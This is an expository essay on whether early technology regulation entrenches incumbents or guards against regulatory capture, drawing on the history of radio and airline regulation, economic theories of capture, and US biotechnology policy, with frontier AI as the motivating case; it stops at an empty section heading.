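# Does early technology regulation entrench incumbents or keep them from capturing the rules?

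## What the question asks

Governments regulate a technology by setting conditions on who may make, sell or use it, and they have to choose when to start. They may act before anyone has a product to sell, or decades later, when a few companies serve most customers. Legislators have faced this choice with radio, air travel, genetic engineering and the web, and now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

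Much of the argument over timing concerns competition. People who want early rules say that firms are still too weak at that stage to write the rules themselves. People who want to wait say that early rules protect incumbents at the expense of entrants. Incumbents are firms already established in a market when a rule is made, or in a neighbouring market that the new technology threatens. Entrants are firms that start competing after the incumbents are established. In the debate over AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the history of internet governance that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may hand the industry control over its own regulation.

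Two separate matters are in play here, who influenced a rule and what the rule did to competition, and each needs its own word.

### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture means that rules, or their enforcement, serve the regulated firms because those firms influenced them. Entrenchment means that a rule makes an incumbent harder to challenge, whether or not the incumbent sought the rule.

Writers on regulation have often inferred that an industry captured a rule from the fact that it benefited. The economist George Stigler, who gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971, held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On that principle, a rule was meant for whoever gains from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this test is much too easy to meet, because every rule moves money from some people to others and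 so always has winners. They think a claim of capture should include an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that this standard may miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake.

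*Law Proofing the Future* cites a looser definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts as capture any process through which special interests affect what the state does. But firms lobby on most laws that affect them, so under this definition almost every law is captured, and the term is of little use in an argument about when to regulate.

Capture and entrenchment can occur together or separately, as an invented industry shows. Suppose a country has one large maker of delivery drones and a dozen small ones. The large maker's lawyers draft a safety standard around its patented landing gear, the agency adopts the draft, and the small makers must buy a licence from their rival or close. The large maker has captured that rule, and the rule entrenches it. Now suppose instead that all thirteen makers persuade the agency to stop enforcing its limit on night-time noise. Residents sleep worse, while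 every maker saves the same amount on each drone, as would a newcomer. The industry has captured the agency's enforcement without entrenching any incumbent. In a third case, a drone falls on a school, and the legislature, over the protests of the whole industry, orders every maker to staff a control room around the clock. The large maker already has one, but half of the small makers shut down. This rule entrenches the large maker even though nobody captured it. Finally, suppose the agency requires a five-dollar reflector on every drone. No maker asked for the rule and it changes no maker's competitive position, so it involves neither capture nor entrenchment.

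People arguing about timing most often overlook the control room example. A legislature can be wholly independent of an industry and still give the market to its largest firm. People also tend to overlook the noise limit, because they think of capture as keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture", and they think it accounts for most of the complaints about capture in recent decades.

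Real cases are harder to classify. In 2009 the US Congress debated whether to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger recount that Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the dominant firm, was the bill's loudest supporter, while the smaller R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Economists call this tactic, supporting a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself, "raising rivals' costs". But putting cigarettes under a health regulator may also have been in the public interest, and if so the law does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, however hard Philip Morris lobbied for it. Even a rule that does meet the definition may be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefit to the public but the public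 is still better off than with no rule.

### Three meanings of "early"

A rule can be early because no products are on sale yet, because the market has not yet concentrated, or because nobody yet knows the harms. A market is more concentrated when a few firms hold more of its sales or users. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so four equal firms score 2,500 and a monopolist scores 10,000.

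The United States set its biotechnology policy in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework, which divided oversight among three existing agencies. According to the FDA's timeline, the agency approved genetically engineered insulin in 1982, and the first engineered produce, a tomato, went on sale in 1994. The framework therefore came four years after the first engineered medicine and eight years before the first engineered food crop. There was not yet a market for engineered crops that could have become concentrated, and their dangers were still largely conjecture, so the framework was early for crops in all three senses. However, large and powerful seed and pesticide companies already operated in neighbouring markets.

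Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for much of what their users post. The law came after companies had begun selling online access and services but before the market became concentrated. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. Congress knew about online libel and pornography but could know little about the harms that might come from services that ranked posts for billions of people.

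The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on handling personal data, came late by all three measures. When it took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook already led online advertising, and people had been complaining about tracking for years.

Which sense of "early" matters depends on the argument. The claim that young firms are too weak to write the rules depends on market concentration, and it can be wrong even before any product is on sale if there are strong incumbents in adjacent markets. The claim that legislators should wait until they know more depends on how well the harms are understood. The date of first sale matters most for approval regulation, which forbids selling a product until an agency has cleared it, because such a rule can keep a product off the market only if it is in force before sales begin.

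### What a fixed cost does to small firms

When a rule entrenches incumbents, with or without capture, it usually does so through fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with a firm's size. A rule might require every firm to spend $10 million a year on a testing laboratory, lawyers and a reporting office. A firm with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 per cent. If the smaller firm's profit before this expense were 10 per cent of revenue, the rule would cost twice that profit.

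The design of the rule can change this. A rule can have a coverage threshold, which is the size, spending or computing power above which it applies, or it can impose a cost proportional to revenue. The table shows both designs applied to the same firms and to a third, medium-sized firm.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Flat cost of $10 million | Flat cost, firms under $500 million exempt | Cost of 0.05% of revenue |
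|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | nothing | $25,000 (0.05%) |
| $500 million | $10 million (2%) | $10 million (2%) | $250,000 (0.05%) |
| $20 billion | $10 million (0.05%) | $10 million (0.05%) | $10 million (0.05%) |

The threshold helps the smallest firm but not the middle one, which still carries forty times the leader's burden. A firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million gains $1 million in revenue but takes on $10 million in costs, so it has a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to the leader. And if small firms can do as much damage as large ones, the exemption gives up protection in exchange for competition. A proportional cost has none of these faults, but few duties work that way, since something like a laboratory costs the same whatever the firm's size. It is easy to make the cost proportional when the state does the work itself and charges for it.

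Britain does something like that under its Online Safety Act 2023. The communications regulator, Ofcom, recovers the cost of enforcing the act through fees, as its *Online safety fees* (2025) explains. Providers with at least £250 million of relevant worldwide revenue all pay the same percentage, unless their relevant revenue from UK users is below £10 million. Kendall (2025), the minister who approved the scheme, wrote in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that this exemption should encourage companies to enter the British market. Ofcom's early indication of the rate, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*, was 0.02 to 0.03 per cent, so a firm exactly at the threshold would owe between £50,000 and £75,000. The EU charges a similar fee to online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users and, Euronews (2025) reports, caps it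 at 0.05 per cent of worldwide profit. These fees pay for the regulators. Firms also have to pay their own lawyers and moderators, and that spending need not follow the same proportion.

Measured compliance costs do not fall as neatly with firm size as the arithmetic suggests. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks. It is highest at firms of around 500 employees, about 47 per cent above the smallest firms and 18 per cent above the largest. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the study proposes that fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms, and uneven enforcement explain the pattern. If that is right, exemptions protect the smallest firms, and the burden falls most heavily on firms that have outgrown the exemptions, which are also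 the most likely to threaten a market leader. The estimate comes from a survey of operating firms' payrolls, so it cannot count firms that never opened because of a rule.

The kind of cost a rule imposes also affects which firms lobby for it. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, a fixed cost hurts every firm directly but helps the survivors by driving out the weakest, and a large firm can gain more than it loses. A cost on each unit sold, such as a cigarette tax, gives no firm that advantage, and firms of all sizes resist it. They trained an algorithm to sort more than 20,000 US lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser rules. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raised the likelihood of supporting stricter rules by 12 percentage points. This figure is rough, because the algorithm was right 86 to 87 per cent of the time and many reports showed no clear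 stance. It is good evidence that large firms often have a motive to support stricter rules, but not that they got their way on any given rule.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A classic account of the timing problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once a technology's consequences are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the damage is easy to see, but the roads, suburbs and oil industry that grew up around the car make it hard to undo.

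Late control is hard partly for technical reasons, since changing one part of a system means changing whatever depends on it. There are also political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. This is close to the argument for regulating before firms are strong. But the other half of the dilemma, that the state knows little about a technology early on, weakens that argument. A technology's builders usually know the most about it at that stage, and *Law Proofing the Future* lists this gap in knowledge among the conditions that favour capture. An early regulator may therefore need the firms' help to write a rule, even if they lack the power to dictate it.

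Genus and Stirling stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge proposed several ways round the problem, such as keeping a range of technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The best known is to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to reverse. Rules, like machines, can be easy to correct. Britain's £250 million threshold is one example, because the minister must keep the figure under review.

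Croy objects that the advice assumes the knowledge Collingridge says nobody has. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. For example, the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar view from the record of how societies have managed new technologies, and concludes that the dilemma is real but far from disabling. Societies have done fairly well where the danger came through a familiar mechanism, as when a new factory process gives off a known pollutant. They have done worse where the mechanism was new, where the risk depended on how people would respond, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. How much a legislature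 gives up by acting early therefore depends on the kind of technology it is regulating.

### What would settle a case

To show that a rule entrenched anyone, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule. A leader whose share rises after a law takes effect might have gained share anyway. Suppose the largest firm's share of a market goes from 50 to 60 per cent in a country that adopts a rule, and from 50 to 57 per cent in a similar country that does not. If the two markets would otherwise have moved together, the rule accounts for three of the ten points. Researchers usually defend that assumption by checking that the two markets moved together before the rule. When a rule covers only firms above a threshold, researchers can also compare firms just above it with firms just below it.

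Broad statistical studies cannot settle this question. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to estimate the cost of significant US regulations from 1970 to 2018 and found that rising costs reduced the sales and profitability of small firms and increased those of large ones. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, found that regulation held back the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, most of all in industries that spend heavily on lobbying. Both findings make entrenchment a reasonable expectation, but they are averages over rules of every kind. They do not show whether a particular rule entrenched anyone or whether adopting it earlier or later would have made a difference.

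Showing that firms captured a rule takes different evidence from showing that the rule entrenched them. Researchers need drafts, letters, lobbying records and votes to establish what the firms asked for and how the text changed afterwards. A claim about timing also requires comparing the rule with the same rule adopted at a different date, but only one of the two can be observed. The closest substitute is to compare two countries that regulated the same technology at different times, and such countries usually differ in many other ways.

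## What radio and airline regulation had taught by 1986

Scholars who wrote about regulation before 1986 had few controlled comparisons and argued mostly from the histories of particular US agencies. Radio and air travel were two of their favourite cases. In both, Congress set up an agency while the industry was small, and the agency then decided for decades who could compete.

### Radio

Regular broadcasting in the United States began in November 1920, when a Pittsburgh station announced the results of the presidential election. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations. Under the Radio Act of 1912, which dated from the days of wireless telegraphy, licences were free and the Secretary of Commerce could not turn applicants away. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, describes how the secretary, Herbert Hoover, first put every broadcaster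 on a single frequency, then in 1923 spread them over about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large operators such as the telephone company AT&T. When the channels filled up, he stopped issuing licences, although a court had already ruled that he could not refuse them.

From then on, a newcomer had to buy a station that already had a channel. The Chicago Tribune bought one in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor, a union body, asked for a free licence instead, and the department refused. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress in 1926 that a station would cost the unions $250,000 on the market.

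In April 1926 another court ruled that Hoover could not assign frequencies or hours either. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and for the next seven months a licensed station could use whatever channel, power and hours it liked. By December some 75 new stations had gone on the air and about as many had changed wavelength. Stations interfered badly with one another. Mishkind, in *The Great Frequency Move of 1928*, mentions a Los Angeles demonstration called "The Interference Hour", for which eleven stations paired off so that listeners could hear the worst of it. In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission. The commission could license a station if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission replaced it in 1934.

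For decades, the usual explanation for radio regulation was that interference had forced Congress to act. The economist Ronald Coase disputed this in 1959. He argued that stations interfered with each other because nobody owned a frequency, much as people would get in each other's way if anyone could grow wheat or park cars in the same field. Congress could have marked out the frequencies and sold them, but Coase thought legislators had failed to see this.

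Hazlett argues that they saw it well and that broadcasters wanted something more favorable to them than a market. His best evidence is what the leading broadcasters requested in November 1925, at a conference Hoover had called, when interference was under control and the ruling that let stations change frequencies freely was still five months away. They asked for "the non-issuance of additional broadcasting licenses", an end to sharing time with other stations, and no change to existing channels. They also voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by half. They worried that Hoover's authority to refuse newcomers was weak, and a "public interest" test written into law would secure it.

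A court also came close to solving the interference problem without Congress. In November 1926 a Chicago judge ordered a station to stay 50 kilocycles away from WGN, the Tribune's station, because WGN had used its frequency first. Within weeks both houses of Congress passed a resolution requiring stations to sign away any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett interprets this as legislators acting before the courts could put radio beyond their control. The economist Charlotte Twight objects that Congress was moving towards a law months before the ruling, so the case may have mattered less than he thinks.

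The new commission's first decisions suited the established stations. In April 1927 it declined to widen the broadcast band, saying a change would inconvenience listeners. Broadcasters then had one megahertz of the 23 that radio users of all kinds occupied. Hazlett points out that listeners could have kept hearing the old stations on their old sets, and only those who wanted more stations would have needed to buy a new set.

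But the commission also had serious interference to fix. According to the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928), 698 stations were sharing 90 channels in July 1927. An early reshuffle had helped in the big cities, but stations on the same channel still produced a whistle that was "ruining reception in rural areas". In March 1928 Congress ordered an equal division of stations, channels and power among five regions. The commission told 164 stations to show that they deserved to stay on the air, and 62 lost their licences, 32 by default. In November 1928 it moved much of the country's broadcasting to new frequencies and reserved 40 channels for powerful stations that farm households could hear without interference.

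The national networks benefited most. By the end of 1938, all but two of the stations on these clear channels belonged to the NBC and CBS networks. The Federal Radio Commission denied favouring networks, saying it had picked stations for their history, popularity and quality of equipment, and that many had joined a network only afterwards. That may well be true, but those criteria favoured stations that had started early and had money to spend. Universities and other educational broadcasters fared worst. The commission gave nearly all of them part-time slots, and their number fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

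The commission was also weak, with no legal staff until June 1928 and no engineering division until August. Its first general counsel, Louis Caldwell, had represented several stations before the commission that April.

Broadcasters did not always get their way. RCA, the leading radio company, and the National Association of Broadcasters backed a rival bill that would have left licensing with Hoover's department. In 1928 the association and two other trade groups asked the commission to change existing assignments as little as possible, but the commission went ahead with a general reallocation.

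*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) is the main reply to Hazlett. Moss and Fein agree that legislators understood the property-rights option, but think they rejected it because they feared a few owners would come to control political speech. Unlike newspapers, stations were limited in number by the available frequencies. One congressman called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future". The act also barred foreigners from holding licences, which broadcasters had no reason to ask for because it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations. Moss and Fein concede that the regulators favoured commercial stations from the beginning, but deny that this shows a deal between broadcasters and Congress.

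Hazlett (2014), in a sequel to the 1990 article, answers that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seeing seven years of results. That shows what Congress was willing to accept, but it cannot show what Congress wanted in 1927. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because legislators may have sincerely feared a monopoly and still created a commission that depended on the largest stations for its lawyers and its idea of good service. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss (the same Moss), the evidence that broadcasters captured the commission's decisions is stronger than the evidence that they captured the act.

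Either way, the rules entrenched the stations that already had good channels, and did so early in the industry's life. When the act passed, NBC was only months old and hundreds of firms were broadcasting. Many of the strongest had come from related industries such as newspapers, telephones and radio manufacturing.

### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put American air travel under federal control, and in 1940 a new agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, took over economic regulation. An airline needed a "trunk certificate" from the Board to fly the major interstate routes, and the Board also had to approve its fares. Carriers already flying in 1938 received their certificates more or less automatically. *Airline Deregulation*, published by the free-market Heritage Foundation shortly before Congress repealed the system, counts 79 applications for trunk certificates from 1950 onwards,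 many from airlines offering lower fares. The Board rejected or shelved them all. In its whole history it never admitted a new domestic airline to the trunk routes, although traffic grew more than 240-fold. Eighty-six new airlines started in those years, but they had to operate other services, such as local and charter flights.

The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so the airlines it regulated could be compared with carriers that flew only inside California or Texas. Those carriers charged much less than the trunk airlines did for similar distances. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, estimates that travellers could have saved over $1 billion a year between 1969 and 1974 if the regulated airlines had operated like the less regulated ones. The estimate is rough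 because short routes in sunny states are cheaper to fly than a national network, but it is far better evidence than the fact that the trunk airlines liked the system.

The airlines liked regulation. When a Senate subcommittee asked what would happen without it, their trade association replied with a study that included a list of routes at risk of abandonment. Passengers had less success with the Board. In the early 1970s it phased out discount fares for young people, and the many letters and petitions it received had little effect, partly because the writers were not parties to its formal proceedings.

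Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978 and closed the Board at the start of 1985. New airlines entered quickly. Southwest, which had flown only within Texas to avoid the Board's regulation, began flying to other states, and People Express started a no-frills service from Newark in 1981. After inflation, average fares were lower in 1986 than in 1978, but they had also been falling before 1978 as jets replaced propeller aircraft, so deregulation does not account for the whole drop. Many of the new airlines did not last. In 1986 People Express agreed to sell itself to a larger rival, and several of the old airlines were merging. Ending forty years of closed entry, which had protected the incumbents, did not guarantee a market of many small firms.

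### Do agencies age, or do industries buy them?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the first influential account of why agencies end up this way in a 1955 book on the federal regulatory commissions. He described a life cycle that begins when a scandal or hardship leads the public to demand action and, after a long fight, Congress passes a law. The new agency has a sense of mission, but it lacks experience and faces an industry with good lawyers. Then the public loses interest. The agency still needs support for its budget and powers, but only the firms it regulates pay attention to it every day. It settles into routine, avoids conflict and adopts the industry's view of what is reasonable. In old age it mainly defends the industry's existing arrangements.

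On this account, capture happens because firms keep watching after the public stops, and it requires no bribery or planning. A rule is therefore least shaped by the industry just after a public outcry, when legislators have the most reason to resist it. An early rule has no special advantage if there was no outcry behind it, and even a good rule will deteriorate unless something renews public attention.

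The airline and radio records fit this pattern only in part. The Radio Commission had almost no vigorous early period, since it protected the established stations within weeks of opening. The Civil Aeronautics Board also shut out newcomers while it was still young. But when the board was nearly forty, the economist Alfred Kahn became its chairman and began dismantling its controls before Congress passed the repeal.

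George Stigler's 1971 article, which inspired the test of intention by effects described earlier, explains regulatory capture without assuming any decline. Stigler argued that government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes and fix prices. Industries will seek these benefits because they are worth money, and politicians can supply them in return for votes and campaign funds. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually outbid a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a rule adds $4 to each of 50 million air tickets and ten airlines share the proceeds equally, each airline gains $20 million and will spend heavily to keep the rule. A passenger who flies twice a year loses $8, which is less than a day spent protesting would cost.

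Stigler cited the Board's refusal to admit a single new trunk airline as an example. His theory explains that refusal better than Bernstein's does, and it gives little reason to expect that regulating before firms are strong will prevent capture. An industry will want regulation as soon as the benefits outweigh the cost of seeking it, and keeping out entrants may be worth most when the market is new and growing. The broadcasters of 1925, who asked for a ban on new licences five years after the first regular programme, behaved as the theory predicts. The theory is much weaker on repeal, since most of the large airlines opposed deregulation and still lost.

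### Regulators who balance

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered a way to explain both results in 1976. In his model a regulator sets a price, *p*, to win as much political support as possible. Support, *M*, falls as the price rises, because consumers dislike paying more. It rises with the industry's profit, *π*, which itself depends on the price. The regulator therefore raises the price until the support gained from a little more profit equals the support lost among consumers:

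*M*<sub>π</sub> × *π*′(*p*) = −*M*<sub>p</sub>

Here *M*<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, *π*′(*p*) is the profit gained from adding a dollar to the price, and −*M*<sub>p</sub> is the support that the price increase loses among consumers. As long as a higher price loses some consumer support, the right-hand side is positive, so *π*′(*p*) must be positive too. The regulated price is therefore below the monopoly price, where a further increase would add no profit.

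Suppose 100 − *p* people a day fly an invented air route at a fare of *p* dollars, and each passenger costs the airline $20. Competition would push the fare down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. Suppose also that each extra dollar on the fare loses the regulator as much support among passengers as $40 of daily profit wins from airlines. Raising the fare by a dollar from $20 adds about $80 of profit, so the regulator raises it. At $40, another dollar would add only about $40, so the regulator stops. The airlines make $1,200 a day, compared with $1,600 for a monopolist. If passengers had no influence, the fare would go to $60, which is the extreme version of Stigler's case.

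In Hazlett's account of radio, the large stations got free frequencies and protection from entrants, while politicians kept a say over who held a licence. Caldwell complained of constant political pressure on the commission, and later rules required stations to carry local programmes that lost money.

Peltzman's model implies that early regulation tends to help firms and late regulation tends to help consumers. A regulator has the most to gain by stepping in where the price is far from the one that would win the most political support. In a young market with many competing firms, the price is near cost, so a regulator wins support by raising it to please producers. In a monopolised market, the price already maximises profit, so a small cut costs the firm almost nothing and pleases every customer. The conclusion depends on young firms being organised enough to reward the regulator. Broadcasters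 were by 1925, but firms in other new industries may not be.

### Rivals, bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated an industry as one group, but a rule can also help some of its firms at the expense of others. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a large firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule adds $2 to the leader's cost per unit and $5 to everyone else's. The smaller firms cut output or raise their prices, and the market price rises by $4. The leader then earns an extra $2 on each unit. Unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to sell at a loss, and its rivals don't have to close. The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the leader's average cost.

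Incumbents have long used regulation against competitors. A Mercatus Center paper cites Magna Carta, whose standard for cloth matched only the looms of London weavers.

Firms can also come to support a rule they first opposed. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on the US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms that had bought the equipment to meet the limits stopped asking the government to change them, because the cost of that equipment now deterred newcomers. Judging capture only by who supported a law when it passed would miss this shift. The motive to burden rivals is mostly absent before a market has products or a leader, because there are no rivals yet. The exception is a firm in a neighbouring market that could meet the rule more cheaply than a start-up could. Once there is a leader, its motive grows with each entrant it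 has to worry about.

Few politicians want to tell voters that a rule exists to help a large company. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in the same year why they seldom have to. His example was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because drinkers then have to buy from them. The two groups never need to meet. The bootleggers have a reason to pay politicians for the law, which the politicians can defend in public using the Baptists' argument.

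Universities, unions and civil liberties lawyers wanted a "public interest" test for radio because they expected it to favour non-profit stations, and the bill that formed the core of the 1927 act included special protection for educational broadcasters. Commercial stations wanted the same test to keep newcomers out. After the act passed, the campaigners lost at the hearings, where the commission counted audience size and equipment as service to the public. Hazlett suspects that their spokesmen preferred a system that rewarded advocacy, regardless of its effect on the stations they represented. A simpler explanation is that campaigners put their effort into passing a law, while firms still have lawyers available when an agency works out what it means. If so, an early rule with a vague standard is particularly risky, since the agency will fill in the details later, when the firms are bigger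 and the campaigners have moved on.

### Favour without influence

In all these theories, incumbents do well because somebody influences the regulator. Carpenter, the political scientist who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with Moss, asked what would happen if nobody did. Using FDA drug review as his example, he imagined an industry in which all firms had equal political influence and products of equal quality, and an agency had to approve each product before sale.

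The agency in Carpenter's model does not know how dangerous a drug is. It learns from trials, in which the observed harm equals the true danger plus random noise. Approving a harmful drug damages the agency's reputation and is hard to undo. Delay angers patients and the firm but brings more evidence. The agency therefore waits to approve a drug until the expected benefits outweigh both the expected harm and the value of learning more.

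That extra wait is shorter for firms the agency knows. Suppose the agency will accept a drug expected to harm up to 12 patients a year. A company with twenty drugs on the market submits another. The agency expects it to harm 11 and is sure the figure is between 10.5 and 11.5. Another trial is unlikely to change the decision, so the agency approves the drug. A new company submits a drug expected to harm 10, but the true figure might be anywhere from 2 to 18. Another trial could easily reveal that this drug is too dangerous, so the agency waits. The established firm gets its answer first even though its drug is probably worse and the agency has no bias towards large firms or special dislike of risk.

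Being first to treat a disease helps too. Patients with no treatment press the agency hard to approve one. Once they have a drug, approving a second relieves less pressure, so the agency can examine it for longer, even if it is known to be better. Larger firms tend to be first because they have more capital and because a delay that would ruin a start-up does them little harm.

Researchers had long known that large firms get faster approvals, and a 1997 study by Mary Olson found this for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examines 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000 and compares possible explanations, including lobbying and capture. It traces the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants, which grew when firms merged, and to the agency's tendency to favour the first drugs in a disease market. This is good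 evidence that capture was not the main cause in this case, but it covers only one agency, which had an unusually strong reputation to protect. Olson also later found that the large-firm advantage at the FDA had disappeared. Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, show that capture and patient pressure can each lead to faster treatment for the first firms in a market, so the early firms' advantage alone is not enough to tell which was at work.

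Carpenter's argument undercuts Stigler's habit of inferring intentions from results. It implies that an approval agency that opens before a market exists may be free of industry influence and still favour whichever firms apply first and most often. Keeping lobbyists away from the agency would not help, but giving it more information about newcomers, for example by publicly funding their trials, might. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models firms that decide when to submit a product. In the model, a short testing period makes the agency more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms, while a long testing period reverses the pattern.

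## How the United States wrote its biotechnology rules, 1974 to 1992

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and others found a way to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. No company was selling products made with the technique, so the first people with a stake in the rules were the scientists who used it.

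### Scientists write their own rules

In 1974 some molecular biologists called for a pause in certain experiments because they worried that bacteria carrying genes from a dangerous microbe might infect laboratory workers. In 1975 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg convened a meeting at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume. The scientists there agreed on which experiments nobody should attempt and how to contain the rest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned their advice into guidelines in 1976. These bound only researchers with federal money, so private companies could legally ignore them.

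Asilomar was also a way for scientists to keep control of how their work was regulated, according to Kuzma (2022) in *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*. The organisers invited mostly developers and supporters of the technique, plus a few lawyers and journalists, and excluded the public. One organiser later explained that they had wanted to avoid government rules that would be "too rigid, too hard to reverse, and too hard to work within". By 1978 members of Congress had introduced several bills to make the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone, including companies. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against the bills, telling legislators that scientists at Asilomar had overstated the risks, and none of the bills passed. The NIH later relaxed its guidelines.

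The people facing regulation shaped it when the industry barely existed. They were few and well organised, and they knew far more about the subject than any legislator. They may also have been right about the risks, in which case the public lost little.

### A dispute over frost

Investors arrived in 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered living organisms. That year Genentech, a young company, first sold shares to the public, and the price rose from $35 to $89 in 20 minutes. The first products were medicines, which the FDA already had to approve. Farm products were harder to fit into existing rules because companies had to test them outdoors.

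The first big dispute was over bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Some bacteria that live on leaves help ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene responsible and planned to spray the altered bacteria, called "ice-minus", on crops, where they would crowd out the ordinary kind. The NIH approved a field test in June 1983, after amending guidelines that scientists had written for sealed laboratories.

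That month Al Gore, then a congressman, co-chaired a hearing on engineered organisms in the environment and concluded that releasing them carried a low probability of very serious harm. In September the activist Jeremy Rifkin and environmental groups sued the NIH for failing to assess the environmental effects properly. In 1985 an appeals court agreed that the agency had not given them "the rigorous attention" the law demanded. Kuzma sees the lawsuit as a typical move by a coalition without power. The environmental groups widened the argument from laboratory accidents to ecology, where molecular biologists had no special authority, and took it to a court where they could win.

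Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) saw a gap in the law and tried to fill it. By November 1983 the agency's lawyers had claimed authority over ice-minus under the federal pesticide law. They also planned to use the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, for other engineered organisms. In February 1984 a House report prepared under Gore recommended that the EPA oversee every deliberate release that was not legally another agency's responsibility.

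### The White House takes over

The Reagan administration disliked regulation and did not trust the EPA to regulate a young industry. *Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal, 2013), the most detailed account of what followed, draws on interviews with many of the officials involved. John Cohrssen, a White House lawyer, recalled thinking that EPA regulation "could kill the technology". In spring 1984 Christopher DeMuth, who ran the president's deregulation programme at the budget office, proposed moving the subject to a group that reported to the White House. Officials from nearly two dozen agencies began meeting as that group in May, with instructions to rely on existing laws and avoid asking Congress for new ones.

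Several of these officials wanted no new rules at all. At the FDA, Commissioner Frank Young and his assistant Henry Miller, both scientists, thought engineered products were no different from conventionally bred ones. Many divisions of the Department of Agriculture, which funded and carried out crop research, thought the NIH guidelines were enough. The group's first proposal, in December 1984, cut back the EPA's plans but did not settle who would review engineered crops. The White House then encouraged the Department of Agriculture to review them, and Terry Medley, one of the department's lawyers, came to think that some oversight would reassure industry and the public.

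The officials argued longest over whether to regulate the process, meaning any use of recombinant DNA, or the product, meaning the features of a particular organism that might do harm. Elizabeth Milewski, a molecular biologist who moved from the NIH to the EPA in 1986, favoured the process. Scientists had first worried because the technique was new, and it would be hard to define which plants a rule covered without mentioning the technique. Medley and the FDA's staff preferred the product, partly because each existing statute applied to a kind of risk, such as an organism that damages plants or an unsafe substance in food. To regulate a tomato merely because someone had engineered it, an agency would have had to show that engineering itself made tomatoes more dangerous, or ask Congress for a new law. The scientists in the group mostly believed that engineering did not make a plant risky by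 itself, but the product principle also allowed the administration to act without Congress.

### How the framework worked

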